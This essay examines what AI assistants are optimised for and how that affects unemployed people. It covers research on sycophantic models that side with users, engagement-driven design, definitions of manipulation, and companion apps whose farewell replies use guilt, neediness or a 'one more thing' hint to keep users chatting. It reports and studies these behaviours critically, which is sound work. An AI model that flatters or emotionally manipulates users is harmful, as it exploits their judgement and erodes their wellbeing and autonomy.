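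*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 AI models by counting how often their replies endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be different.

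The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. In one experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted it less, but its effect on their opinion of themselves was not clearly different. Flattery therefore seems to work even on people who doubt its source. An assistant's praise can't give a man status, but it can convince him that his manager was entirely to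 blame for his dismissal, and he may then repeat his own mistake in his next job.

These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so the disapproval may have caused part of the difference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In their single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic AI did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's view less.

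Ibrahim and colleagues mainly wanted to know how flattery affects relationships. They first asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. People said that care and recognition of their strengths mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when another 391 people discussed a problem with an AI, they rated a sycophantic one well above a neutral one for care and recognition, and no higher for practical advice.

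In the main experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had twelve conversations with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on their group. The fourth group had no assigned AI. The conversations were about personal matters in which agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three AIs were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions, and none remembered earlier conversations.

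At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they had not spent less time with others. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by a margin of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the margin was only 0.13 points, and people were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. This smaller margin statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which users judge the people around them.

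The drop in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Ruan and colleagues note that the main results compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one rather than with no AI. The results are therefore evidence about flattery, and only weak evidence about whether using an AI is harmful in itself. The study did not focus on people without jobs, but the effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, so there is no sign yet that isolated users are more at risk.

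An assistant's praise may make genuine recognition seem inadequate to someone who gets little of it. After three weeks of an assistant calling every idea insightful, a former colleague's sincere "that was decent work" may sound grudging. Letting users choose an assistant's manner will not necessarily help. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

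### What an assistant can contribute

An assistant can help most by making people's skills known to those who need them. A woman of 57 who ran the payroll at a printing firm until it closed may describe herself as "just admin". If the assistant asks what a bad week at work was like, it may learn that she used to find other people's errors and explain deductions to angry workers. A tenants' association whose members don't understand their service charges could use both skills.

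The assistant should check that the need is real, for instance by asking the organiser what will happen if nobody takes the role. A charity that already has thirty volunteers might accept her out of politeness. The assistant should also ask whether she cares about the tenants' problem. *Good Work*, an essay that criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating concern for others, argues that contributing makes work good for people only if they value contributing. If she joins only to satisfy the employment office, she may help the tenants a great deal but get little sense of purpose from it.

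Once she has agreed to help, the assistant can prepare her by explaining how service charges work, playing an evasive landlord while she practises her questions, and reading her draft letter. If the second total is wrong, it should tell her so that she can correct it before the landlord sees it. If the third paragraph is the strongest, it can say so and explain why, so that she can write another like it. Because she has had a year of rejections, the assistant can be gentle about her mistakes, but it should not hide them. Accurate praise from software doesn't raise her standing, but it helps her do work that may earn the tenants' respect.

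The assistant could also check the accounts in a minute and write her speech for the meeting. The tenants might prefer this, and a family that can't pay its bill should not have to wait so that a volunteer can feel needed. If the assistant left her work that software could do better, her role would be partly a pretence. But the tenants need someone to sit with a neighbour who is ashamed of his arrears, to help them agree on which charges to dispute, and to answer the landlord in person. She should do these things herself, and the tenants are likely to remember her for them. If she enjoys the sums and there is time, she can do those too, and the assistant can compare its total with hers afterwards.

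## What an assistant could be built to maximise

The payroll clerk's assistant let her do the sums when she enjoyed them and did them itself when a family needed an answer. A company with millions of users can't settle such cases one by one, so it chooses a target, which determines how the assistant handles most of them. A target is something the company trains, instructs or commercially manages the system to increase.

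The main candidates are engagement, momentary approval, stated wishes, reflective endorsement, measured flourishing and access to the latent functions of work. Several of these work tolerably well for people with busy weeks but much worse for people with little to fill their time. A 54-year-old hotel receptionist can serve as a test case for all six. She lives alone, wants to work again, and has not had to get up for anything since her hotel closed in March.

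### Engagement

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, usually measured in minutes, messages or return visits. A company gets these figures for every user without surveying anyone. They are somewhat informative because people tend to abandon tools that don't help them, so an assistant that nobody uses twice is probably a bad one.

The receptionist has no job to interrupt her chats, so a change that adds five minutes a day for an employed user might add an hour for her. A company that keeps whichever version of the assistant gets the most minutes will therefore give disproportionate weight to what holds the attention of people with nothing else to do. If she finds weekend shifts at another hotel and uses the assistant less, the company will count that as a loss.

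OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and expects people it helps to keep subscribing. Return visits are a better measure than minutes, because two minutes on a benefits form count as much as two hours of chat. But they are good evidence of usefulness only if the user had other things to do, since the receptionist may open the app every morning either because it helps her or because nobody is expecting her anywhere.

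The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the models should aim to benefit users, not to increase revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But it is hard to decide which time is beneficial. An evening of chat may do the receptionist good in other ways but replace the choir practice she used to attend on Wednesdays.

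A company may at first treat return visits as evidence that its product is useful, then start trying to increase them. The visits then tend to become worse evidence of usefulness, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more simply, saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

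Suppose that, depending on the version of an assistant, users spend between 20 and 40 minutes a day on things that help them and between 0 and 150 minutes chatting out of habit. If managers try fifty versions and keep the one with the highest total, they will almost certainly pick one with a lot of habitual chat, even if nobody intends to, because habit can add 150 minutes to the total and help can add only 20. The same can happen with any measure that is easier to raise by doing something useless than by doing something useful, and it can happen with each of the other five targets.

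### Momentary approval

Momentary approval is how much a person likes a reply at the time, shown by a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two drafts. Developers already train models on these judgements. Approval is often worth having, since the receptionist can tell at once whether an explanation of her redundancy pay makes sense.

A rating becomes misleading when the benefit comes after it. Suppose the assistant suggests that the receptionist ring the hotel's former head of housekeeping. She winces and gives the reply two stars. If the two women have lunch the following week and enjoy it, she won't change the rating. Training on many such ratings will teach a model not to suggest the call. Someone at work would also hear from colleagues and managers whether the assistant's advice had been any good, but the receptionist has fewer people to correct it.

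*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that training an assistant on people's preferences can work against their wellbeing, because they may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. In the loneliness experiment, for example, French participants rated the daily AI conversations as pleasant even though they ended the month lonelier. In the flattery experiment, just over half the people who tried Ibrahim and colleagues' three versions wanted to keep the sycophantic one.

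OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, "sometimes saying what sounded nice instead of what was actually helpful". It withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback, and said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. This was a sensible response, but long-term usefulness is much harder to measure than a thumbs-up, and measuring it still requires deciding what counts as useful.

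### Stated wishes and adaptive preferences

An assistant could instead do whatever people ask, within the limits of safety and law. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, came fairly close to this. Its first general principle was to maximise helpfulness and freedom for users, and it described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". This approach is attractive because the receptionist knows about her own life, including her sore hip and the sister she isn't speaking to, and no developer gets to decide that she watches too much television.

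Developers know how to address the problem of assistants taking requests too literally. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, asks the model to consider the "final goals" behind a request as well as its wording. A programmer who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices. Similarly, someone who asks for a cover letter wants a job.

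But a person's final goals can also shrink. In April the receptionist asked for vacancies at four-star hotels, and in June for any reception work within an hour's travel. By November she was asking only for something to watch. Each request was sincere, and an assistant that found her an excellent series in November would have done what she wanted.

Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, which means wanting less because little is available. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compared it to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, which eases his frustration but gets him no grapes. Elster asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people in lasting hardship, including some unemployed people, learn to take pleasure in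 small mercies, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well they are living. In Marienthal, Jahoda and colleagues found that schoolchildren wished for much cheaper Christmas presents than children in nearby villages did.

An assistant with a memory can make this worse. If it learns from the receptionist's autumn requests that she likes crime series, it will suggest more of them, and she will have even less reason to think about hotels. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the latest Model Spec has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's picture of what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises its advice in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) as using a person's history without overgeneralising from it. That is difficult here, because an assistant that has seen twenty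 requests for television can predict tomorrow's request well but has little evidence of what she would want if a hotel rang.

Modest wishes are not always adaptive preferences. Elster distinguished the fox, who calls the grapes he can't reach sour, from people who deliberately change what they want, as Stoics and Buddhists try to. A retired hotel porter who wants nothing beyond his allotment and the cricket may have thought for years about what he wants. A developer who assumes that poor or jobless people don't know what they want also has an excuse to ignore them whenever it is convenient.

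An assistant can learn more about whether someone wants work by offering a real option. It might tell the receptionist that a hotel two bus stops away needs someone on Saturday mornings, that the manager has said the hours are flexible, and that the pay would not reduce her benefits. If she turns this down, her refusal is much better evidence of what she wants than her silence about jobs she thinks don't exist, and the assistant can then help her find something good to watch.

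### Reflective endorsement

Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give to a habit, goal or reliance after thinking it over with adequate information. It is central to how Anthropic describes acceptable dependence on AI. Askell and colleagues write that people may rely on Claude in ways that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so depending on Claude for code is fine unless they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

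The constitution also rejects engagement as an end in itself. Anthropic wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Anthropic published the document in January 2026, and in late November the company's *Claude's Constitution* web page still presented it as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

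The test is useful in the receptionist's case because it separates kinds of reliance that usage figures don't distinguish. She would probably be happy for an assistant to deal with the benefits office for the rest of her life, but she might feel differently about one that provides most of her conversation.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, announces a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Fryer, who thought unemployment harmed people by restricting their agency, could have endorsed that aim.

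In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec criticises models that optimise for immediate approval and also models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model should consider how a user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given time to think. For example, it can tell a person about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Almost everyone can imagine regretting an angry email, but the receptionist's two hours of chat each evening are much harder to judge.

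One reason is that nobody can observe what she would think on reflection, so a developer has to ask her or predict her answer. A prediction trained on what users like to hear would measure momentary approval again. Asking is better, but people may not be able to judge a habit while they still have it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, many people who gave up AI assistants said their social lives had improved, which they could hardly have known beforehand. The receptionist's view of her evening chats would be more informative after a week without them than at the end of a good conversation.

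On reflection, people who share the norm to work may also judge themselves too harshly, condemning every idle afternoon, including the ones that did them good. The receptionist might endorse an assistant that sends her back to the vacancy lists six times a day, because she thinks a healthy woman of 54 ought to be looking all the time. If three hotels in her town have closed and she has already applied to all the others, another four hours of searching will achieve very little, and knowing this might change what she expects of herself. The assistant can tell her, but doing so influences the judgement that was supposed to guide it.

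Laukkonen and colleagues discuss an older and much more ambitious version of the idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had longer to deliberate. Their own approach doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent answer. This caution also makes sense for one person, since the receptionist may sincerely give a different answer on a bright May morning than on a wet November evening.

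### Measured flourishing

Flourishing means a life that is good in several respects at once, including health, relationships, meaning, character and security. An assistant built to maximise it could notice problems that a single number would not show, such as when a user feels cheerful but has lost touch with her friends.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want flourishing to become a technical goal of AI research. They argue that work on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, has mostly tried to prevent harm. A system can pass every safety test and still do its users little good. They compare alignment work to psychology, which focused on illness for most of the twentieth century before it began to study what makes lives go well. They use "positive alignment" to mean building AI that remains safe and also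 actively supports human and ecological flourishing, with users and communities deciding what flourishing involves.

Laukkonen and colleagues group theories of the good life into four families. Hedonic theories equate the good life with happiness, and desire theories equate it with getting what one wants, including what one wishes one wanted. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionist theories focus on developing capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. The receptionist's evening chats may do well by the first two standards and badly by the others. Laukkonen and colleagues want a system to balance all four, so a developer still has to decide how much each should count.

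Positive alignment is a research programme, and nobody has yet built an assistant based on it. Its proposals cover every stage of development. Researchers would write tests for good outcomes as well as harmful ones, and add examples of wise and helpful conversation to the training data instead of only filtering out toxic ones. An assistant's memory would let it support a person's longer-term aims.

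Ruan and colleagues offer something closer to a formula. Their Flourishing Metrics combine survey answers with other records on six dimensions of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual (which includes meaning and purpose) and planetary (the state of the natural environment). In its simplest form, the total is a weighted average:

*F = w₁ × physical + w₂ × emotional + w₃ × financial + w₄ × relational + w₅ × spiritual + w₆ × planetary*

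The six weights add up to 1. To compare projects, Ruan and colleagues divide the change in *F* by the resources that went into it, *C*, and call the result the Return on Flourishing:

*RoF = ΔF / C*

They also suggest how flourishing could enter an AI system's own objective, *R*:

*R = αΠ + βF*

Here *Π* stands for a conventional goal such as profit or engagement, and *α* and *β* set the weight of each part. A company that puts nearly all the weight on *Π* would mostly be maximising profit or engagement, and flourishing would count for little.

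An average can rise despite a serious loss in one area. Suppose all six weights are equal and the receptionist starts with these scores out of ten: physical wellbeing 6, emotional 5, financial 4, relational 5, spiritual 4 and planetary 6, which makes *F* 5.0. After six months with a charming assistant that also sorts out her bills, her emotional score has risen to 8 and her financial score to 5, but her relational score has fallen to 3 because she has stopped seeing people. *F* is now 5.3, so by this measure the assistant has succeeded.

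Ruan and colleagues therefore add conditions that an AI project should meet before anyone expands it. Its overall return must be positive compared with what would have happened without it, and that result must hold under other reasonable weights and measures. No important dimension may fall below a threshold agreed in advance, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The project must also do at least as well as feasible alternatives. If the threshold were 4 on every dimension, the receptionist's assistant would fail no matter how cheerful the receptionist was.

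These floors are separate from the formula for *R*, so a company that trained a system on *R* alone would leave them out. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues warn against maximising the Return on Flourishing automatically. They have not yet tested the framework in a field trial or worked out the weights from data.

The framework also has problems when applied to people without jobs. An evaluator who includes users' time in *C* and prices it at their hourly wage would treat the receptionist's time as free. An assistant could then take five hours of her day, improve her mood slightly and still show an excellent return. The framework also omits time structure and has no separate dimension for status, where unemployed people fall furthest behind. Dignity and belonging appear under relational wellbeing, but a woman with loving friends could score well there and still dread being asked what she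 does for a living.

A company would also struggle to tell whether its assistant caused a change in *F*. A cut in benefits or a hip replacement could affect the receptionist's life far more than any app does.

### Access to the latent functions

The last candidate is access to the latent functions that a job used to provide. A person has this access if she can find, outside the app, somewhere to be at a set time, people to deal with, someone who benefits from what she does, social standing, and a reason to be active. She is free to turn any of these down. Because they all happen away from the screen, an assistant can't meet the target just by being good company.

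The target leaves out money, which had the strongest independent link to mental health in Paul and colleagues' figures. An assistant that found the receptionist three volunteer roles but missed a benefit she was entitled to would do very well on the five functions while she fell behind with the rent. The target therefore has to include help with income.

Goodhart's law is a particular danger here, because the functions that are easiest to count matter least. Software can count meetings in a calendar or steps on a phone, but collective purpose and status depend on whether other people benefit from the receptionist's work and what they think of her. A company that needs to show progress by the end of the quarter will be tempted to raise the numbers it has. The receptionist could then have a calendar full of coffee mornings where nobody would notice if she stayed away.

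Many people, including most retirees, also don't need all five functions. An assistant that tried to raise all of them for a happily retired porter would treat his free mornings as a problem to solve, and would bring back the expectation to work that he had just escaped. This target suits people who miss what a job gave them, and an assistant can find out whether someone does only by asking.

### Whether practice has followed

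Publishing good aims is easier than building a system that follows them, and both companies admit that their models fall short. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The 2025 version contained nearly the same admission. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution's ideals.

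*SpecEval* (2025) measured how far models fall short of their developers' rules for how they should behave. It tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of these rules, with the developers' own models judging the replies. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%, even though a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when its developer's own model is the judge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The test also covers behaviour in general, so it doesn't measure how well any model protects a user's long-term wellbeing.

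In research on flattery, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions much more readily than people did. This is hard to reconcile with any aim beyond winning users' approval in the moment.

Testing an assistant's replies can't show how a company runs its product, such as how often it sends notifications or which version it keeps after a trial. Developers disclose little about these decisions. In August 2025 OpenAI began asking users during long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. This is somewhat better evidence of its intentions than a statement of values, because it could reduce the time people spend using the product. However, a user can dismiss the reminder with one tap on "Keep chatting".

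Other companies also build products on the same models and can give them their own aims within the developers' limits. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI gave those companies' instructions priority over users' requests, partly because it expected overly restrictive products to lose out in an open market. Askell and colleagues say Claude should generally follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, since a business may have a good reason for it and the potential for harm is low. A job-search service could therefore offer the receptionist an assistant that rewrites her CV but won't talk about how the rejections are affecting her. Even if she read both developers' documents, she would not know what aims a particular app on her phone had been given.

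### Choosing between three designs

Which assistant people get can depend on what it is meant to maximise. In this invented example, an employment service has money for one assistant and has tried three designs with similar groups of unemployed people.

| Design | Minutes a day | Rating out of 5 | Human contacts a week | Goals chosen by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 4.7 | 3 | 80% |
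| B | 35 | 4.3 | 7 | 90% |
| C | 50 | 3.1 | 8 | 40% |

Design A is a warm companion that is always ready to talk. Design B asks people what they want to do, helps them arrange it with others and then leaves them to it. Design C signs people up for activities it has picked and keeps messaging them until they go.

If the service compares designs by minutes or ratings, it will buy A, whose users see the fewest people. If it compares them only by human contacts, it will buy C, whose users choose fewer than half of their own goals. If it requires that users choose at least 70% of their goals and then picks the design with the most human contacts, it will buy B.

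The service could try to reach the same result by adding the two figures together, but it would have to decide how many contacts self-direction is worth. B scores highest if moving from no self-chosen goals to entirely self-chosen ones is worth more than two contacts a week, and C scores highest if it is worth less. A can never score highest, because B does better on both counts. With a floor, the service doesn't have to convert one figure into the other. It does have to choose where to set the floor, but the choice doesn't have to be very precise, because any level above 40% and up to 90% leads to B.

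The floor can't protect the service from Goodhart's law after the purchase. If the service pays B's supplier for each contact, the supplier may start counting a "good morning" to the postman as a contact. The supplier can also keep the share of self-chosen goals high by writing three goals itself and asking the user to tick one. Even when people choose freely, they may choose less ambitious goals than they once had. Design A's users chose 80% of their goals themselves, but some of those goals may have been to finish another series.

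The service should also look at how individuals fare as well as the average. An average of seven contacts a week could include a carer who has none because she can't leave her husband alone, and the rule that no group may suffer an unacceptable loss would require someone to check for cases like hers. A few people might do better with C. The receptionist, for example, may know that she backs out of things and want an assistant that signs her up and doesn't let her argue. Laukkonen and colleagues would call this consented guidance, because she has authorised it to serve her own larger goals. The service could buy B for everyone and add a stricter setting that people can switch on and off for themselves.

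## Engagement, manipulation and dependence

Users of the employment service's Design A spent three hours a day with it. They may have enjoyed the company, fallen into a habit or found it awkward to leave, and usage time doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The difference matters a great deal to people with empty days, who could spend three hours on an app for any of them.

### What counts as manipulation

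*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, in contrast to persuasion and coercion, which are open. Its example is a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that summer evenings bring more customers and more commission, or if she offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens to sack anyone who refuses. In both cases, the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account. If she makes that threat without the power to sack anyone, she manipulates them, because they don't know the threat is empty.

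Deception is only one way to manipulate people. A man who wants to win an argument with his partner can casually mention something she already feels guilty about. Everything he says may be true, but he is using her guilt to wear her down on an unrelated matter.

Influence can also be hidden even when people see it, if it violates an assumption they normally rely on. Smokers don't need to understand the psychology of a graphic warning on a cigarette packet, because they correctly assume that health officials want to discourage them from smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, smokers could rightly feel manipulated.

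On this definition, an open guilt trip is not manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks it often is. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She can see what he is doing but cancels the trip anyway. Susser and colleagues would reply that she made her own decision, though for a bad reason. Klenk argues that manipulators are careless rather than secretive, in that they choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person any good reason to do what they want.

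The disagreement affects policy. If influence stops counting as manipulation once people see through it, governments can respond by teaching users to spot it and leave companies alone. Klenk thinks this conclusion is wrong. For judging companion apps, it is more useful to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of engaging it, because that covers both hidden influence and guilt trips.

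Enjoyment doesn't fit this definition. A retired woman who reads a novel until two in the morning stays up because she enjoys it. Forming a habit doesn't fit it either, since a habit is something a person does without deciding each time, like switching on the radio at breakfast. But manipulation can start a habit, and the habit may continue long after the manipulation stops.

### Four cases

Suppose a companion app tells a man it will miss him. If he has set up a role-play in which his character leaves for war, the message is part of a story he chose. But if he has just typed that he is going to meet his brother, it implies that he is leaving someone lonely behind, which the app's maker has no good reason to believe. He may know this and still feel bad about going. In this second case the message is manipulative, because it works through guilt and gives him no real reason to stay.

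A streak counter, which shows how many days in a row someone has done something, is usually open about its purpose. It also plays on people's dislike of losing what they have built up. A man who wants to walk every day may be glad of that if the streak counts his walks, but a streak for opening the app measures something the company cares about. If he breaks a 200-day app streak by spending a weekend with his sister, and the company offers to restore it for a fee, the company is exploiting his reluctance to lose it.

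A morning greeting that a user has asked for is not manipulation. She knows why it arrives, and it may become a habit she is happy with. But if the company later adds "I had a strange dream about you, want to hear it?", it is using her permission for a greeting to send something she didn't agree to.

A cliffhanger at midnight is harder to judge. Serial stories have always had them, and someone who asks for a thriller in instalments expects one. But the company might find that users stay longest when the cliffhanger comes just after they mention being tired, and time it accordingly. The user would think the plot had reached an exciting point, when her tiredness had triggered the twist. Susser and colleagues consider this kind of targeting especially worrying because it is tailored to one person's weakness.

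### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Many users say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and in more than half of some very long ones. The app can then reply one last time before the user leaves.

The researchers tested how six popular companion apps use that chance. They had GPT-4o play the user, make small talk for four exchanges and then send a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used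 these tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the experiment, said goodbye, and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

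The table combines the results. The shares are percentages of the manipulative replies in the test of real apps, and they add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average extra stay | Inclination to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
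| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hint of something more | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | – | 3% | not tested | not tested |

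People stayed in the chat six times as long after the hint as after a plain farewell, and sent an average of 3.6 further messages instead of 0.2. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made them more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more than the comparison group did. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it can work without a long relationship.

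The other tactics often provoked people into answering back. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and about 43% were polite about it. One told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". People who keep saying they are leaving have presumably noticed that something is delaying them, so an influence can still work after people notice it. Susser and colleagues could answer that these people chose to be polite. But an app that uses good manners to delay someone who wants to go to bed is exploiting their judgement, whether or not they notice.

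The hint may count as manipulation even on the stricter definition. When someone says they have "one more thing" to say, people assume they do, but a chatbot can produce the line without having anything to add. Readers rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but were no more inclined to quit the app over it. Competition may therefore drive out companions that grab users by the arm, but not those that use the more effective hint.

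The tests of real apps show what the apps wrote but not why. For three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and creators may have written some of these to be possessive. In the experiments, the researchers decided when people should say goodbye, so some participants may not have wanted to leave yet. No participant stayed more than ten minutes or came back the next day. The results are good evidence that a single line can delay someone from leaving, but they can't show that such lines create lasting habits.

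### How it can happen without anyone intending it

The hint gained 82 seconds over a plain farewell, which is trivial for one user. If the effect were the same in a commercial app, a company whose users said goodbye a million times a day would gain almost 23,000 hours of use a day.

Companies that sell advertising earn more when users stay longer, because those users see more advertisements. Subscription companies benefit less directly, since people tend to renew what they use often. Training on user approval adds a third pressure, because people may give high ratings to a chatbot that seems sorry to see them go. A language model has learned from many stories and messages in which people beg each other to stay, so some of its replies will sound like that. Choosing the versions that people use most favours these clingy replies, as it favours habitual chat, even if no employee wrote them.

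The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 came about in a similar way. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that the share of users who returned each day and week had become the key measure of ChatGPT's success. In April the company tested several versions on users. People came back more often to one that staff called "HH", so it became the favourite. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too flattering, but managers released it anyway.

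The newspaper also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of them would have had a crisis without ChatGPT, but the cases are still a reason for a company to worry about a version that agrees with everything, even if most users like it.

According to both Klenk and Susser et al., a manipulator must be trying to influence someone, so a model that has become clingy by accident is a difficult case for their definitions. But Susser et al. also describe manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This idea fits companies better. Before April 2025, OpenAI's managers could perhaps have said they didn't know what was bringing users back. Once their own staff had told them, they had good reason to expect that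 flattery was part of it.

OpenAI then made ChatGPT less flattering, and people used it less. According to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), the company spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to increase use without bringing back the earlier problems. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, OpenAI restored a warmer tone that users had missed. In December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay work on advertising.

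OpenAI's stated aims have improved since then, but its Model Spec doesn't cover how to choose between versions being tested. A company could show that it had changed by publishing the measures it uses to choose, along with examples of popular versions it rejected.

### Whether people without jobs are more exposed

A shop assistant chatting with an AI assistant at midnight will probably stop because they have to be at work by nine, but an unemployed hotel receptionist with nothing to get up for has no such limit.

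This is plausible, but the experiments on goodbyes didn't test it. De Freitas and colleagues compared different messages, not people with and without jobs, and their ten-minute limit ended any conversation that participants hadn't ended themselves. The French researchers who studied daily AI conversations didn't plan to compare the two groups either. A company could measure how long its users stay after a goodbye, but it would also need to know which of them were out of work.

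Having somewhere to be may protect people, whether or not they have a job. Susser and colleagues describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who were trying to stop for the day, telling them, for instance, that they were $10 away from making $330. These drivers had work, but nobody else decided when their shift ended. Retirees, by contrast, report about as much time structure as employees. If the argument about the alarm clock is right, it applies to anyone who has nowhere to be next. That includes many unemployed people and some drivers, but probably not the grandfather who does the school run.

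People without jobs may also be more exposed because they miss being needed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that a companion can appeal to a person's wish to look after someone as well as their wish for comfort. A user who leaves a companion that seems upset gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who appears to need help. The paper suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable because they have fewer others to care for. A laid-off nurse could be vulnerable for a similar reason.

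The evidence for this is still weak. In the goodbye experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed in the chat, and needy messages worked no better than most of the others. But those participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt usually depends on a closer relationship. A nurse who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react differently.

An assistant can set a limit for someone whose day has none. If a user says at nine that she wants to be in bed by eleven, it can say goodnight at ten to eleven and stop, and it should not save an interesting question for the end.

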